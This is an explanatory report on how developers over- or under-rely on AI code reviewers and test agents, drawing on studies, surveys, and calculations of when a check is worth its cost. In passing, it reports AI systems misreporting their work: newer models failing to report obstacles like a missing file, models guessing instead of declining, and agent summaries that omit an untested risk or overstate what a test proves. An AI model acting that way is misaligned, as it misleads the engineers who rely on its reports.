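In one false alarm, CodeRabbit gave a "critical" warning that a page would load data forever. The developer replied that the server controls when loading stops, which the tool had apparently missed. In another case, it recommended adding error handling to a prototype that deliberately had none. In about 42 per cent of rejections, as in this second case, the comment was reasonable but the developer didn't want the change.

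The acceptance rate rose by about half a percentage point a month between September 2023 and September 2025. The share of rejections due to invalid comments fell, while the share due to style or deliberate choices grew. The tool therefore seems to have improved faster at analysing code than at matching a team's preferences.

The 56 per cent rejection rate probably overstates how often developers reject the tool's advice. CodeRabbit posted 332,693 comments in these projects, and developers replied to only 9 per cent of them. A developer who agrees with a comment may just fix the code, while one who disagrees is more likely to explain why. GPT-5.1 sorted most of the replies and was instructed to count a reply as a rejection unless it clearly fitted another category.

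Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, found a much more favourable response to three other AI reviewers. They studied 54,713 of the reviewers' comments in 341 Python projects. Developers marked 72.9 per cent of GitHub Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2 per cent of Cursor's and 54.8 per cent of Codex's. These rates can overstate acceptance, because marking a comment as resolved takes one click and doesn't require a change to the code. They can also understate it. In a sample of 470 unresolved comments with replies, developers had accepted the advice in 114 cases without marking the comment as resolved.

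Both studies report higher rates than the 16.6 per cent adoption in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*. The three studies cover different tools and count different things, so they don't contradict each other. None measures accuracy, and none followed the same developers over time to see whether false alarms made them miss a real defect later. That effect is plausible, and Google planned for it, but these studies don't show how large it is for AI reviewers.

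Surveys suggest that developers trust AI tools mainly when they can check the results. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, 14,304 people answered a question about trust in the output of AI tools or agents. Of these, 48 per cent trusted the output when they could easily verify it, 16 per cent for low-risk tasks only, and another 16 per cent for many tasks but not important decisions. Only 7 per cent trusted it even for important decisions, and 12 per cent did not trust AI for most tasks.

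Stack Overflow compares the 87 per cent who now have some trust with 31 per cent a year earlier, but it changed the answer options in between, so much of the rise may come from the wording. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that in the earlier survey 46 per cent distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33 per cent trusted it. In another 2025 survey, Google Cloud found that 30 per cent had little or no trust in AI-generated code, although 90 per cent used AI at work. These questions were about AI tools in general. Distrust may also be reasonable when a tool is often wrong.

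If trust depends on easy verification, a good warning should be quick to check. Cynthia and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of a resolved comment was a suggested edit that the developer could apply directly. But an edit that is easy to apply can still be hard to verify. A failing test that reproduces the problem would be better evidence, as long as the test's expected result is correct.

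### The cost of hiding doubtful warnings

If an AI code reviewer posts fewer warnings to reduce false alarms, developers will trust the remaining warnings more. However, the tool will also leave some real defects unreported, and developers won't know which ones.

An AI code reviewer can make mostly useful comments and still miss most defects. In a test by Pereira and colleagues, AI judges rated 78 per cent of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool found only 8.1 per cent of the known defects. A team that judged it by its comments would probably be satisfied, because the comments would not reveal the defects it had missed.

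A filter that learns from developers' reactions can make the problem of ignored warnings worse. Lin and colleagues trained small models to predict which comments developers would reject, so that a tool could drop them before posting. The best model scored 76 per cent on F1, which combines precision and recall. Such a filter would save time, but it predicts rejection rather than error. If developers keep dismissing a true warning because they don't understand it, the filter will learn to hide that warning.

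Google's limit has a similar weakness, since it counts a real but misunderstood fault against the check that found it. The team can respond by explaining the fault better, which is one of the limit's strengths, or by dropping the check. *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives*, an Amazon paper, points out that a low rate of fixes can mean either that the warnings are false or that developers can't act on them. It is worth finding out which is true before switching off a check.

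A quieter tool can help engineers catch more defects if they would skip many of a noisier tool's warnings. Suppose the team can set its reviewer to flag only 1 per cent of clean changes, but recall then falls from 80 to 50 per cent. The tool reports 25 of the 50 defects instead of 40, with about 10 false alarms instead of 95. If engineers read every warning, they find 15 more defects with the noisier setting. If they read every warning from the quieter setting but skip more than three in eight from the noisier one, missing true and false warnings at the same rate, they find more defects with the quieter setting.

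That calculation assumes that engineers skip warnings at random. The noisy setting keeps its advantage for longer if they can tell at a glance which warnings are serious, but loses all of it if they turn the tool off.

The team can use different settings for different parts of its code. For example, it could post doubtful warnings about payments, where a missed defect is expensive, and hide them for page layout. It could also record the hidden warnings and compare them with the bugs that customers later report. Without this record, the team can't count the real defects it has hidden along with the false alarms.

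## Why people accept automated results they should have questioned

Engineers who ignore an AI reviewer's correct warnings rely on it too little, but the same engineers can also accept a passing test or a reassuring summary that turns out to be wrong. Nobody has time to check every result, and some are not worth checking, so accepting a wrong one is not necessarily a sign of laziness or blind faith in machines.

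### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the result is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check finds the error if there is one, *L* is the loss the error would cause, and *c* is the cost of checking.

Suppose an AI agent reports that an online shop's new discount works. An engineer could read the tests behind the report in 20 minutes, which would cost the shop €20. An undetected error would cost €2,000 in refunds and repairs, and reading the tests would reveal it half the time. If 5 per cent of such reports are wrong, the check saves 0.05 × 0.5 × €2,000 = €50 on average, which is more than the €20 it costs, so it is worth doing.

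If the engineer believes that only 1 per cent of these reports are wrong, the expected saving falls to €10, and skipping the check looks sensible. The engineer has reasoned correctly from a wrong value of *p*, which is easy to get wrong. If customers complain about only one faulty change in five, a tool that is wrong 5 per cent of the time will appear to be wrong 1 per cent of the time. Even an engineer who noticed every error could be misled at first, because such a tool has about a one-in-five chance of getting 30 reports in a row right.

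People can also skip a worthwhile check because someone else would bear the loss. Suppose a developer has an AI agent write a change, and testing it before review would take €40 worth of the developer's time. The change has a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious fault that would cost the company €1,000, and testing would find the fault 60 per cent of the time. Testing therefore saves the company €60 on average. But most of the €1,000 is the time of the reviewer and of the colleagues who repair the live system. If the developer's own share is €50, testing saves the developer only €3 on average.

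Better information about the tool would not solve this problem, because even if every change were faulty, testing would cost the developer €40 in effort and save only €30.

One developer interviewed at Microsoft for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* described colleagues who send out whatever the AI agent produced and expect other people to catch the mistakes. Another complained of "zero responsibility on the authors". The study's survey results were more mixed. Compared with before AI-assisted coding, 35 per cent of respondents more often found problems that the author should have caught, but 28 per cent found them less often, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the interviewees had unusually heavy review loads, so they may see more of these problems than other developers do.

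The inequality is a simple version of an idea that *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested outside software. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of a correct answer. In five experiments, 731 people recruited online worked on mazes with a simulated AI that suggested which of four exits was correct. Its accuracy was usually 80 per cent.

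When people saw only the AI's suggested exit, they accepted more wrong answers in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. In the largest mazes, they accepted fewer wrong answers if the display also showed the AI's route, because they could see where it went through a wall. A written list of directions ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, presumably because it took too much effort to follow. When the part of the route beyond the wall turned blue, nobody accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw this version.

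People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct one earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent, so over-reliance depended on both how much effort checking took and what people stood to lose. The experiments provide less evidence about *p*, because the researchers deliberately removed anything likely to change how much people trusted the AI. The maze task also required no expertise, and choosing a wrong exit harmed nobody.

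### Complex code and the "AI" label

A common explanation for over-reliance is that people defer to machines because they are machines. To test this, Singh and colleagues asked 385 participants in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) to review a set of code changes and accept or reject a proposed revision, which was labelled as coming from a person or an AI. The study also varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether the revision was correct.

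Participants were more likely to accept an incorrect revision when the code was complex. The researchers found no statistical evidence that the label affected acceptance or changed the effect of complexity.

The AI label had no detectable effect on how many wrong revisions people accepted, whereas people who deferred to machines as such would have accepted more under that label. Some of what looks like deference to AI is therefore probably the difficulty of judging somebody else's code. The experiment does not rule out a small effect of the label. It also can't show whether real AI-written code is harder to judge than human-written code, because the researchers varied the label independently of the code.

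Two smaller experiments also give little support to the idea that people automatically defer to machines. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 37 students accepted slightly fewer changes when they were labelled as machine-made, though the machine was an automated repair tool from before the era of language models. In the other, 28 students validated and repaired code written by a language model, and those who knew its source put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better on some measures.

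Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, asking each the same questions about human-written and AI-written changes. About 65 per cent initially trusted the AI-written changes less. The share who would block approval while they still had doubts was 19 per cent for human-written changes and 44 per cent for AI-written ones. These answers are self-reported, and someone who expresses suspicion of AI-written code in a survey may still approve it when busy.

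Little evidence supports the claim that code reviewers defer to a tool just because it is a machine. Reviewers could still come to defer to a particular tool after using it for months, which an experiment with a single decision would not detect.

### How well programmers judge AI-written assertions

Checking a result helps only if the person can recognise a wrong one. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested this with 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers. Each participant saw ten short functions, with a description of each function and an assertion about its result. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models, wrote the assertions. Participants had to assume the function was correct and decide whether the assertion was correct.

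They recognised 74 per cent of the correct assertions but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, so they approved about half of the assertions they should have rejected. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was right or wrong, and whether they had judged it correctly or not.

One function listed the numbers that two lists had in common, each number once. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is a single 1, but an incorrect assertion expected 1 to appear twice. Only 10 per cent of participants who saw this assertion realised it was wrong, while 92 per cent of those who saw the correct version recognised it as correct.

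At these rates, reading assertions would be a weak check. Suppose a model writes 100 assertions, 10 of them wrong. An engineer as accurate as the participants would reject about 5 of the wrong assertions and 23 of the right ones. About 5 of the 72 or so approved assertions would still be wrong, so reading every assertion would reduce the error rate only from 10 to 7 per cent, and the engineer would feel fairly sure of the result. Engineers who know the product, or who run the assertions on a few examples, should do better.

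Participants who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97, so people in a hurry have a reason to accept.

Some assertions came with a comment, also written by a model, explaining what they checked. The researchers expected good comments to help, but even comments that described the assertion exactly brought no detectable improvement. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions did the clearest harm, and participants were less accurate with them than with exact comments. With these incomplete comments, participants were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent with no comment, although the researchers treat that comparison as only anecdotal. They were still more confident than without a comment, at 4.25 out of 5 compared with 3.99. The effect on accuracy was only just statistically significant and needs to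 be replicated.

The study included no human-written assertions for comparison, so it does not show that participants accepted the assertions because an AI had written them. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people may be biased towards accepting AI output, or that finding a logical error may be harder than confirming there isn't one.

A follow-up in which 10 developers thought aloud fits the second explanation better. The developers often compared the assertion with the description piece by piece. This works well when a whole condition is missing, but less well when all the right words are there and the logic is wrong. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of their 50 judgements and got 7 of those wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38.

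Neither years of programming nor familiarity with Python or language models predicted how accurately participants judged the assertions. O'Brien and colleagues surveyed scientists and found that less experienced programmers had more confidence in the AI than in themselves, while experienced programmers had more confidence in themselves. Both groups, however, reported checking the AI's code in much the same ways. Experience may therefore affect people's confidence in a tool more than it affects how they use its output.

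### Where reviewers look after reading the tool's report

An automated result can also influence where people look for errors. In the code review experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers who started from ChatGPT's review found no more of the serious planted problems than those who worked alone. The lines of code they commented on suggest that ChatGPT's review affected where they looked.

Individual reviews covered roughly the same amount of code with or without ChatGPT's help, but developers who worked without it commented on more varied parts of the code. Together, their 24 reviews covered 484 different lines, compared with 371 for the 24 reviews that started from a ChatGPT review.

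The difference was clear in a program that converts numbers between formats. Three developers working alone found a total of eight problems in places that only one of them mentioned, while three who started from ChatGPT's review found only three. Teams usually ask for a second reviewer to get a fresh look, and they get less of one if both reviewers start from the same AI report.

One of the serious problems ChatGPT missed was a hexadecimal (base 16) conversion that used base 8. A developer who checks only the lines mentioned in the AI's review has almost no chance of finding an error like this elsewhere in the file. In the inequality, starting from the tool's report lowers *d* for every problem the tool missed.

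The developers over-relied on ChatGPT by treating its list of some problems as a guide to where all the problems were, not by believing whatever it reported. They considered its comments and dropped some, and many of those they kept were presumably valid. They were no more confident in the reviews they did with ChatGPT than in those they did alone, so asking them how sure they felt would not have revealed the over-reliance.

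### How strong the evidence is for each condition

Researchers and developers suggest several conditions that make people more likely to accept a wrong result. The table shows how six of them would affect the decision to check and how well the evidence supports each.

| Condition | Effect on the decision to check | Evidence that it increases over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Checking takes longer and finds less | Good, including a controlled experiment on code review |
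| Costly verification | Checking takes more effort | Good in maze experiments, indirect in software |
| Fluent explanations | An error seems less likely | Mixed, with a clearer effect on confidence than on decisions |
| Time pressure | Each minute of checking costs more | Mixed, and mostly from outside software |
| Long runs of correct output | An error seems less likely | Suggestive, but greater trust may have been justified |
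| Diffused responsibility | Each person bears less of the loss | Weak, with no direct measure of missed defects |

Complexity and verification effort overlap, because complex code usually takes longer to check. The maze experiments separated them by changing the explanation while keeping the maze the same size. Complexity is only part of the problem. In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, the incorrect assertions were slightly more complex than the correct ones, but this difference did not explain why programmers missed so many of the incorrect ones.

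In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) points out that programmers who change unfamiliar code soon discover whether they understand it, because they can't make progress otherwise. Someone reviewing an AI-written change that has already passed its automated tests gets no such warning. Spinellis adds that a different person can often spot a human programmer's mistake by thinking differently, whereas a language model's mistakes tend to look plausible to everyone. The argument is persuasive, but the essay presents no data of its own.

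In one of the studies in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people read long answers from an early version of GPT-4 and then checked them online. They knew that the model was usually, but not always, right. Checking made them more confident in its answers, even when the answers were wrong. A check that misses an error can therefore leave people worse off than before, because they now believe they have ruled it out.

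It is less clear that fluent explanations make people accept more wrong results. In the maze experiments, written directions did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanation. In the assertion study, the effect of comments on accuracy did not differ between correct and incorrect assertions.

Time pressure may be one reason. In the survey for *Level Up!*, 41 per cent of developers felt pressure to review faster at least half the time, and 35 per cent said that at least half the time their reviews were less thorough than they wanted. For each problem, far more respondents said it had become more common since the introduction of AI-assisted coding than said it had become rarer. The survey did not measure errors, so it does not show whether hurried reviews were more often wrong.

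The most direct measurement of this comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Both times, half of the images had a time limit. The experts replaced a correct estimate with an incorrect one from the AI at a rate of about 7 per cent.

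The time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The experts also gave the AI's estimates more weight when short of time. That can be reasonable, because the AI improved their performance overall and reduced the effect of the time limit. Earlier studies disagree on whether people rely more or less on automation under time pressure.

**Long runs of correct output.** Reviewers seem to become more willing to approve AI-written code as they see more of it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes by AI agents in open-source projects. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 28 per cent in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42 per cent in the latest tenth. The average number of comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

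Reviewers became more lenient towards agents' changes in particular. In January 2025 they approved 31 per cent of agents' changes and 38 per cent of human-written changes in the same projects. By June the approval rate for agents' changes was about 10 percentage points higher than for people's. People may start out wary of AI-written code and relax as they get used to it, which might explain why experiments with labels find no deference.

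Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers approved changes more automatically and inspected them less. But developers updated all four main AI agents during 2025, and the study did not measure code quality. If the agents were writing better code, reviewers were right to approve more of it. The fall in comments is consistent with either explanation, because reviewers have less to write about code they are happy with. The records also show how many agent-written changes each person had reviewed, but not how many had turned out to be correct.

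**Diffused responsibility.** When the author of a code change asks a whole team to review it, each member may assume that somebody else will. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes a trial at Meta with about 12,500 authors. For half of them, whenever the author had named only a group, the system picked a reviewer at random from the three most suitable people. Changes then spent 11.6 per cent less time in review, and the time reviewers spent on each one did not fall significantly. The trial did not measure whether reviewers caught more defects.

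AI reviewers could spread responsibility further, because the author and the human reviewer may each expect the tool to catch mistakes. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), a study of open-source projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, found signs that ownership had become less clear. Contributors began handing more of their changes to automated agents, and projects accepted a smaller share of the agents' changes. The lower acceptance rate at least suggests that maintainers weren't approving everything.

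Unclear responsibility can also make people more careful. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29 per cent of practitioners gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, twice the share who gave it for a human-written one. To find out which reaction is more common, researchers would have to link what happened during review to later defects, which *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists among the studies still to be done.

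Many developers suspect that they rely on AI reviewers too much. In *Level Up!*, 46 per cent of respondents worried at least half the time after using AI that their own review had been insufficient. They offered helpful strategies for the other main difficulties with AI review, but not for this one.

### Twelve ways to over-rely on a test agent

Most of these experiments asked people to judge a single output. AI test agents, which can choose, write, run and update tests, produce a long chain of outputs, and an engineer can rely too much on any of them. Enoiu (2026), in *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing*, divides this over-reliance into twelve modes.

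Enoiu illustrates several of these reasons with an industrial control system whose requirements have changed. Agent A detects the change, rewrites the boundary tests (which try values on either side of a limit) and asks Agent B to check how the inputs interact. Agent B reports no failures, but it has tested only single interactions. Agent C flags an important interaction that remains untested, but the summary the engineer reads leaves this out.

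To see all twelve modes in this scenario, suppose the system controls a boiler. Its relief valve used to open at a pressure of 10 bar. It must now open at 8 bar whenever the temperature is above 90 °C, even if an operator has switched the boiler to manual control. Agent B has tested pressure with temperature, and pressure with manual control, but never all three together.

| Mode | What the engineer accepts without checking |
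|---|---|
| Test goal | Agent A concentrates on the pressure limit, although manual control is the greater risk. |
| Test strategy | Agent A uses boundary tests, although the new rule is mainly about combinations. |
| Claim | Agent A describes a test as proof that the valve works when hot, but the test never raises the temperature. |
| Reason | Agent B exists "to cover input interactions", so the engineer assumes that it covers them. |
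| Evidence | Agent B provides a log of hundreds of passing runs, none of which combines all three inputs. |
| Test argument | Agent B reasons that if the inputs work in pairs, they must work together. |
| Test execution | The summary reports no failures and does not mention what nobody tested. |
| Oracle | One test still expects the valve to open at 10 bar when hot, because Agent A took the value from the old code. |
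| Delegation | Agent A has passed the interaction tests to Agent B, so they must be in good hands. |
| Regeneration | Agent A has rewritten the tests, so they must be at least as good as the old ones. |
| Escalation | No agent has asked for help, so the engineer assumes that none is needed. |
| Maintenance | A test that someone wrote after a real accident keeps its name but no longer checks for the same fault. |

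The list is useful because an engineer can be careful about one of these points and careless about another. For example, someone might verify every expected value but never ask whether the agent chose the right risk to test. Agent C's warning also shows that the information an engineer needs may already exist in the system without reaching the person who decides.

However, the taxonomy is conceptual and untested. Enoiu calls it a working taxonomy and acknowledges that, without case studies, claims about these forms of over-reliance remain a matter of interpretation. Some modes overlap, such as accepting an agent's claim and accepting its argument for the claim, and an engineer who approves the boiler's tests after reading the summary may make all twelve errors at once. Nobody knows how common each mode is or whether engineers experience them as separate decisions.

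Participants in the assertion study approved half of the incorrect assertions, which is some evidence about one mode, reliance on a faulty oracle. Most of the other modes have no comparable measurement.

Even so, the list suggests one reason people may underestimate *p*. If each of the twelve points independently has a 2 per cent chance of hiding a fault, the chance that at least one does is about 22 per cent. An engineer who reads a tidy summary and thinks of only one thing that could have gone wrong will put the risk at 2 per cent, and may reasonably decide on that basis not to look further.

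## Measuring trust and matching it to a tool's reliability

A team that wants its engineers to trust an AI tool the right amount needs to know how often the tool is wrong and how often the engineers notice its errors. Surveys of how engineers feel about the tool and logs of how much of its output they accept are easier to collect, but they don't measure either rate.

### What an acceptance rate hides

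Suppose an AI tool makes 100 suggestions about the online shop's code, and 80 of them are right. A reviewer accepts 80 suggestions, so the acceptance rate matches the tool's reliability exactly. But the reviewer may have accepted 68 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones. Two rates show the problem:

over-acceptance rate = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ all wrong suggestions = 12 ÷ 20 = 60 per cent

under-acceptance rate = right suggestions rejected ÷ all right suggestions = 12 ÷ 80 = 15 per cent

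The table compares this reviewer with three others who also accept 80 suggestions.

| Reviewer | Right suggestions accepted (of 80) | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 20) | Over-acceptance | Under-acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 80 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| The reviewer above | 68 | 12 | 60% | 15% |
| Picks 80 at random | 64 | 16 | 80% | 20% |
| Accepts every error | 60 | 20 | 100% | 25% |

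If someone can't tell correct advice from wrong advice, the rate at which they accept wrong advice and the rate at which they reject correct advice add up to about 100 per cent, whether they accept everything, nothing or a random selection. A lower total means they have some ability to tell the difference. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the total was 88 per cent with simple advice and 87 per cent with detailed advice.

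Acceptance also depends on factors that have little to do with whether the code is correct. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that acceptance was more common among developers and projects that had accepted many suggestions before, and among people using older versions of their code editor. The editor's version probably doesn't reflect the quality of the suggestions, though a history of acceptance may.

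Yu and colleagues found that reviewers approved more of AI agents' changes as they gained experience. They suggest inspecting changes a second time when they come in a long run of approvals from one reviewer. This could be useful, but a run of approvals is weak evidence of carelessness. If 95 per cent of an agent's changes are sound, even a perfect reviewer will approve 20 in a row about 36 per cent of the time. They also suggest showing reviewers their approval rates beside data on later defects, which comes closer to measuring whether reviewers are approving faulty changes.

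Surveys can mislead in a different way, because confidence and accuracy can respond to different things. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 students solve visual puzzles alone, then let them revise their answers after seeing an AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation of it. The AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37 to 50 per cent without changing their confidence, while the explanation raised only their confidence. A researcher relying on a survey at the end would have credited the explanation with the improvement that came from the AI's answer.

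### Planting known defects

A team that wants to measure over-acceptance has to plant defects, because in live work nobody knows for certain which of the tool's results are wrong. The team mixes changes that have known faults with sound ones and runs the AI tool on all of them. Engineers who don't know which changes are faulty then review them, ideally recording a verdict both before and after they see the tool's. For example, an engineer might get the shop's discount function with `> 50` where the rule needs `>= 50`, along with the tool's summary, in which all tests are listed as passing.

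The planted faults should resemble real ones. Tufano and colleagues based their 48 planted problems on a published classification of what reviewers find in practice, and left out faults that would crash a program as too easy to spot. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a comparison of AI reviewers, planted five defects in each of 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Some defects were missing functions. Enoiu recommends using old versions of real software with naturally occurring faults, and recording how often engineers challenge the agent, inspect its evidence or overrule it.

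The people who decide the correct answers for testing an AI tool should do so without seeing the tool's answers. An opinion article in the Hindustan Times describes a study in which crowdworkers labelled texts with or without an AI's suggestions. Workers who saw the suggestions chose labels closer to the AI's, and the AI scored higher when the researchers later tested it against those labels. A team would overestimate its AI reviewer in the same way if it let the reviewer influence the answers used to test it.

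Time spent is an unreliable substitute for all this work, even though most review software records it. The eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), which also used planted faults, found that people spent longer on code labelled as AI-generated without scrutinising it any more closely.

Planted defects have limits too. If an engineer accepts 12 of 20 wrong results, their true over-acceptance rate could be from about 36 to 81 per cent, so it is safer to pool results across a team than to judge one person. Engineers may also check more carefully when they know they are taking part in an exercise, or when half the changes are faulty instead of the usual one in 20. The measured rate is then likely to be lower than the rate in normal work.

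### How much a clean record proves

A team also has to estimate how often the tool is wrong. Suppose engineers have thoroughly checked *n* of its results and found no failures. If the tool fails with probability *p* each time, and the failures are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

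(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

| Results checked, with no failures | Exact upper bound | 3 ÷ *n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

A tool that produces 300 results without a failure could still have a failure rate of 1 per cent. Its true rate may well be much lower, but a tool that fails once in 100 times would produce such a record about one time in 20. One failure among the 300 would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

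This gives the team a rough idea of when it can stop checking. In the shop, a €20 check that catches half of all €2,000 errors pays for itself if more than 2 per cent of the AI agent's reports are wrong. About 150 clean results would put the upper bound below that level. If an error would cost €200,000 instead, the check would pay for itself at a failure rate of 0.02 per cent, and the team would need about 15,000 clean results. For the most expensive failures, a team could not realistically collect enough results to justify skipping a cheap check.

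The calculation assumes that someone would have noticed every failure. If only one in five is noticed, the upper bound for a record with no *known* failures rises to about 15 ÷ *n*. Three hundred apparently clean results would then be compatible with a failure rate of 5 per cent. Checking 150 results properly is therefore better than waiting for complaints about 700.

### When the record stops applying

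How comparable the trials are to the new task matters as much as how many there are. Three hundred sound changes to the shop's page layout are weak evidence of how the same agent will handle discounts. *The Specification as Quality Gate* found that AI reviewers were unreliable on bugs that break a convention of some professional field, but that the AI caught all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years, every time. A team that had built its record on textbook bugs would have been misled about the interest-rate bug, which the AI missed every time. Formal tool qualification, which some safety standards require, is similarly tied to a stated use.

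A new model version also interrupts the record. New versions are usually better overall but can be worse at a particular job. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, for example, more often failed to report obstacles such as a missing file. Changes to a tool's instructions, or to the files it can read, may matter as much. The old record is still a reason for optimism, but strictly, *n* in the 3 ÷ *n* calculation has to restart from zero.

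People are slow to notice on their own when an AI tool becomes less reliable. In *CRiDiT* (2026), a test system that tracks both an AI's reliability and its users' trust, participants left their trust unchanged on 16 of the 25 occasions when the AI got worse. A fixed on-screen warning had almost no visible effect. The researchers chose when to give other prompts rather than randomizing the timing, so the study can't show whether those prompts worked. But it does suggest that teams should not rely on engineers to notice when an update makes a tool less reliable.

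A team can rebuild a software tool's track record quickly by keeping its collection of planted defects and running every new version of the tool on it overnight, which takes some computing. The team should keep the collection private and refresh it periodically, because models can memorize published bugs and their fixes.

### The comparison with a new engineer

People in the industry often compare an AI tool with a new engineer on probation. In an interview with EEWorld, Brian Neff of Liquid Instruments, which sells AI-assisted measuring equipment, argues that people distrust new engineers because they haven't yet demonstrated their ability, not because they are incapable. Oversight relaxes as they demonstrate it. Neff would give AI-generated systems extra scrutiny at first, and less after "thousands of successful applications".

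The comparison gets the starting point right, and the number is not excessive, since it takes 3,000 clean results to bring the upper bound down to 0.1 per cent. The comparison is less helpful for judging what a good record implies. Colleagues can reasonably expect a new engineer who handles a difficult change to the payment system well to manage an easy one. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) points out that reviewers can learn a human author's strengths and weaknesses, whereas a language model's competence is uneven and partly random. A model may pass a hard task and fail an easy one, then do the opposite the next day. Its probation therefore has to cover each kind of task separately.

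A good engineer also asks for help. Monperrus would replace most human code review with AI agents, but concedes that human reviewers usually say when they are unsure about a change, while a language model may silently approve it.

The way people judge human colleagues is not always a good model for judging tools either, because they can be swayed by rank when they should look at a person's record. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), participants reviewed four pieces of code by authors of different seniority, two of whom had reportedly used AI. The author's seniority biased the reviews, but the note about AI did not.

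Neff's most practical advice is to start with a problem the engineer has already solved. Neff asked the company's own AI tool for a data buffer Neff had built by hand. The tool produced questions Neff had not considered and new ways to test the result. This is one favourable story from a vendor. The method is still sound, because an engineer who knows what a good answer looks like can tell whether the tool has produced one.

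### Stated confidence and declining to answer

A tool that attaches a confidence level to each result can help people decide when to check it. The tool's confidence is calibrated if about 90 per cent of the results it rates as 90 per cent certain are right.

A tool's confidence levels need to be higher for right results than for wrong ones, as well as calibrated. A tool that is right 80 per cent of the time and attaches "80 per cent" to every result is perfectly calibrated, but an engineer can't use those levels to decide which results to check.

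In a second experiment with visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues showed some students the probability the AI assigned to each possible answer. These students got 60.5 per cent right, about the same as the AI alone. The researchers then calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5 per cent if they had used the AI's answer when it gave its first choice a much higher probability than its second, and the student's answer otherwise. They devised this rule for data they already had, so it might do less well on new puzzles. It would probably fail for a different model they tested on logic questions, because that model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers.

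A tool can also decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how well models do this, using factual questions from six fields, including software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it fails to answer correctly, which shows how often it guesses when it doesn't know. In October 2026 the rate was 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm announced rates of 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in October and 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, both at maximum effort.

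The firm's overall scores imply that Opus 5.5 gets about 65 of every 100 questions right and 17 wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59 right and 5 wrong. A high rate therefore doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. An engineer who can check each answer in seconds might prefer Opus for the six extra right answers, but one who has to act on unchecked answers would do better with Carbon.

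These questions test a model's memory for facts, whereas an AI code reviewer can read the project before it comments, so the figures are not error rates for code review. They show that very capable models differ widely in how readily they guess, and a team can test for guessing in its own work. For example, the team could remove the requirement about delivery charges from the shop's files, ask the tool whether the discount code is correct, and see whether the tool approves the code or reports that it can't tell.

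### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Engineers can also change how they use a tool without changing the tool. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that make people consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is.

The best-known way to make people think for themselves is to have them answer before they see the AI's answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a book-length guide, describes how this could work in code review. A reviewer might record a verdict before opening the AI's, or name the most likely failure before seeing the test results. The guide cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which such "cognitive forcing functions" reduced over-reliance among 199 participants. That experiment was not about software, and the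 guide warns that busy reviewers may learn to type meaningless answers.

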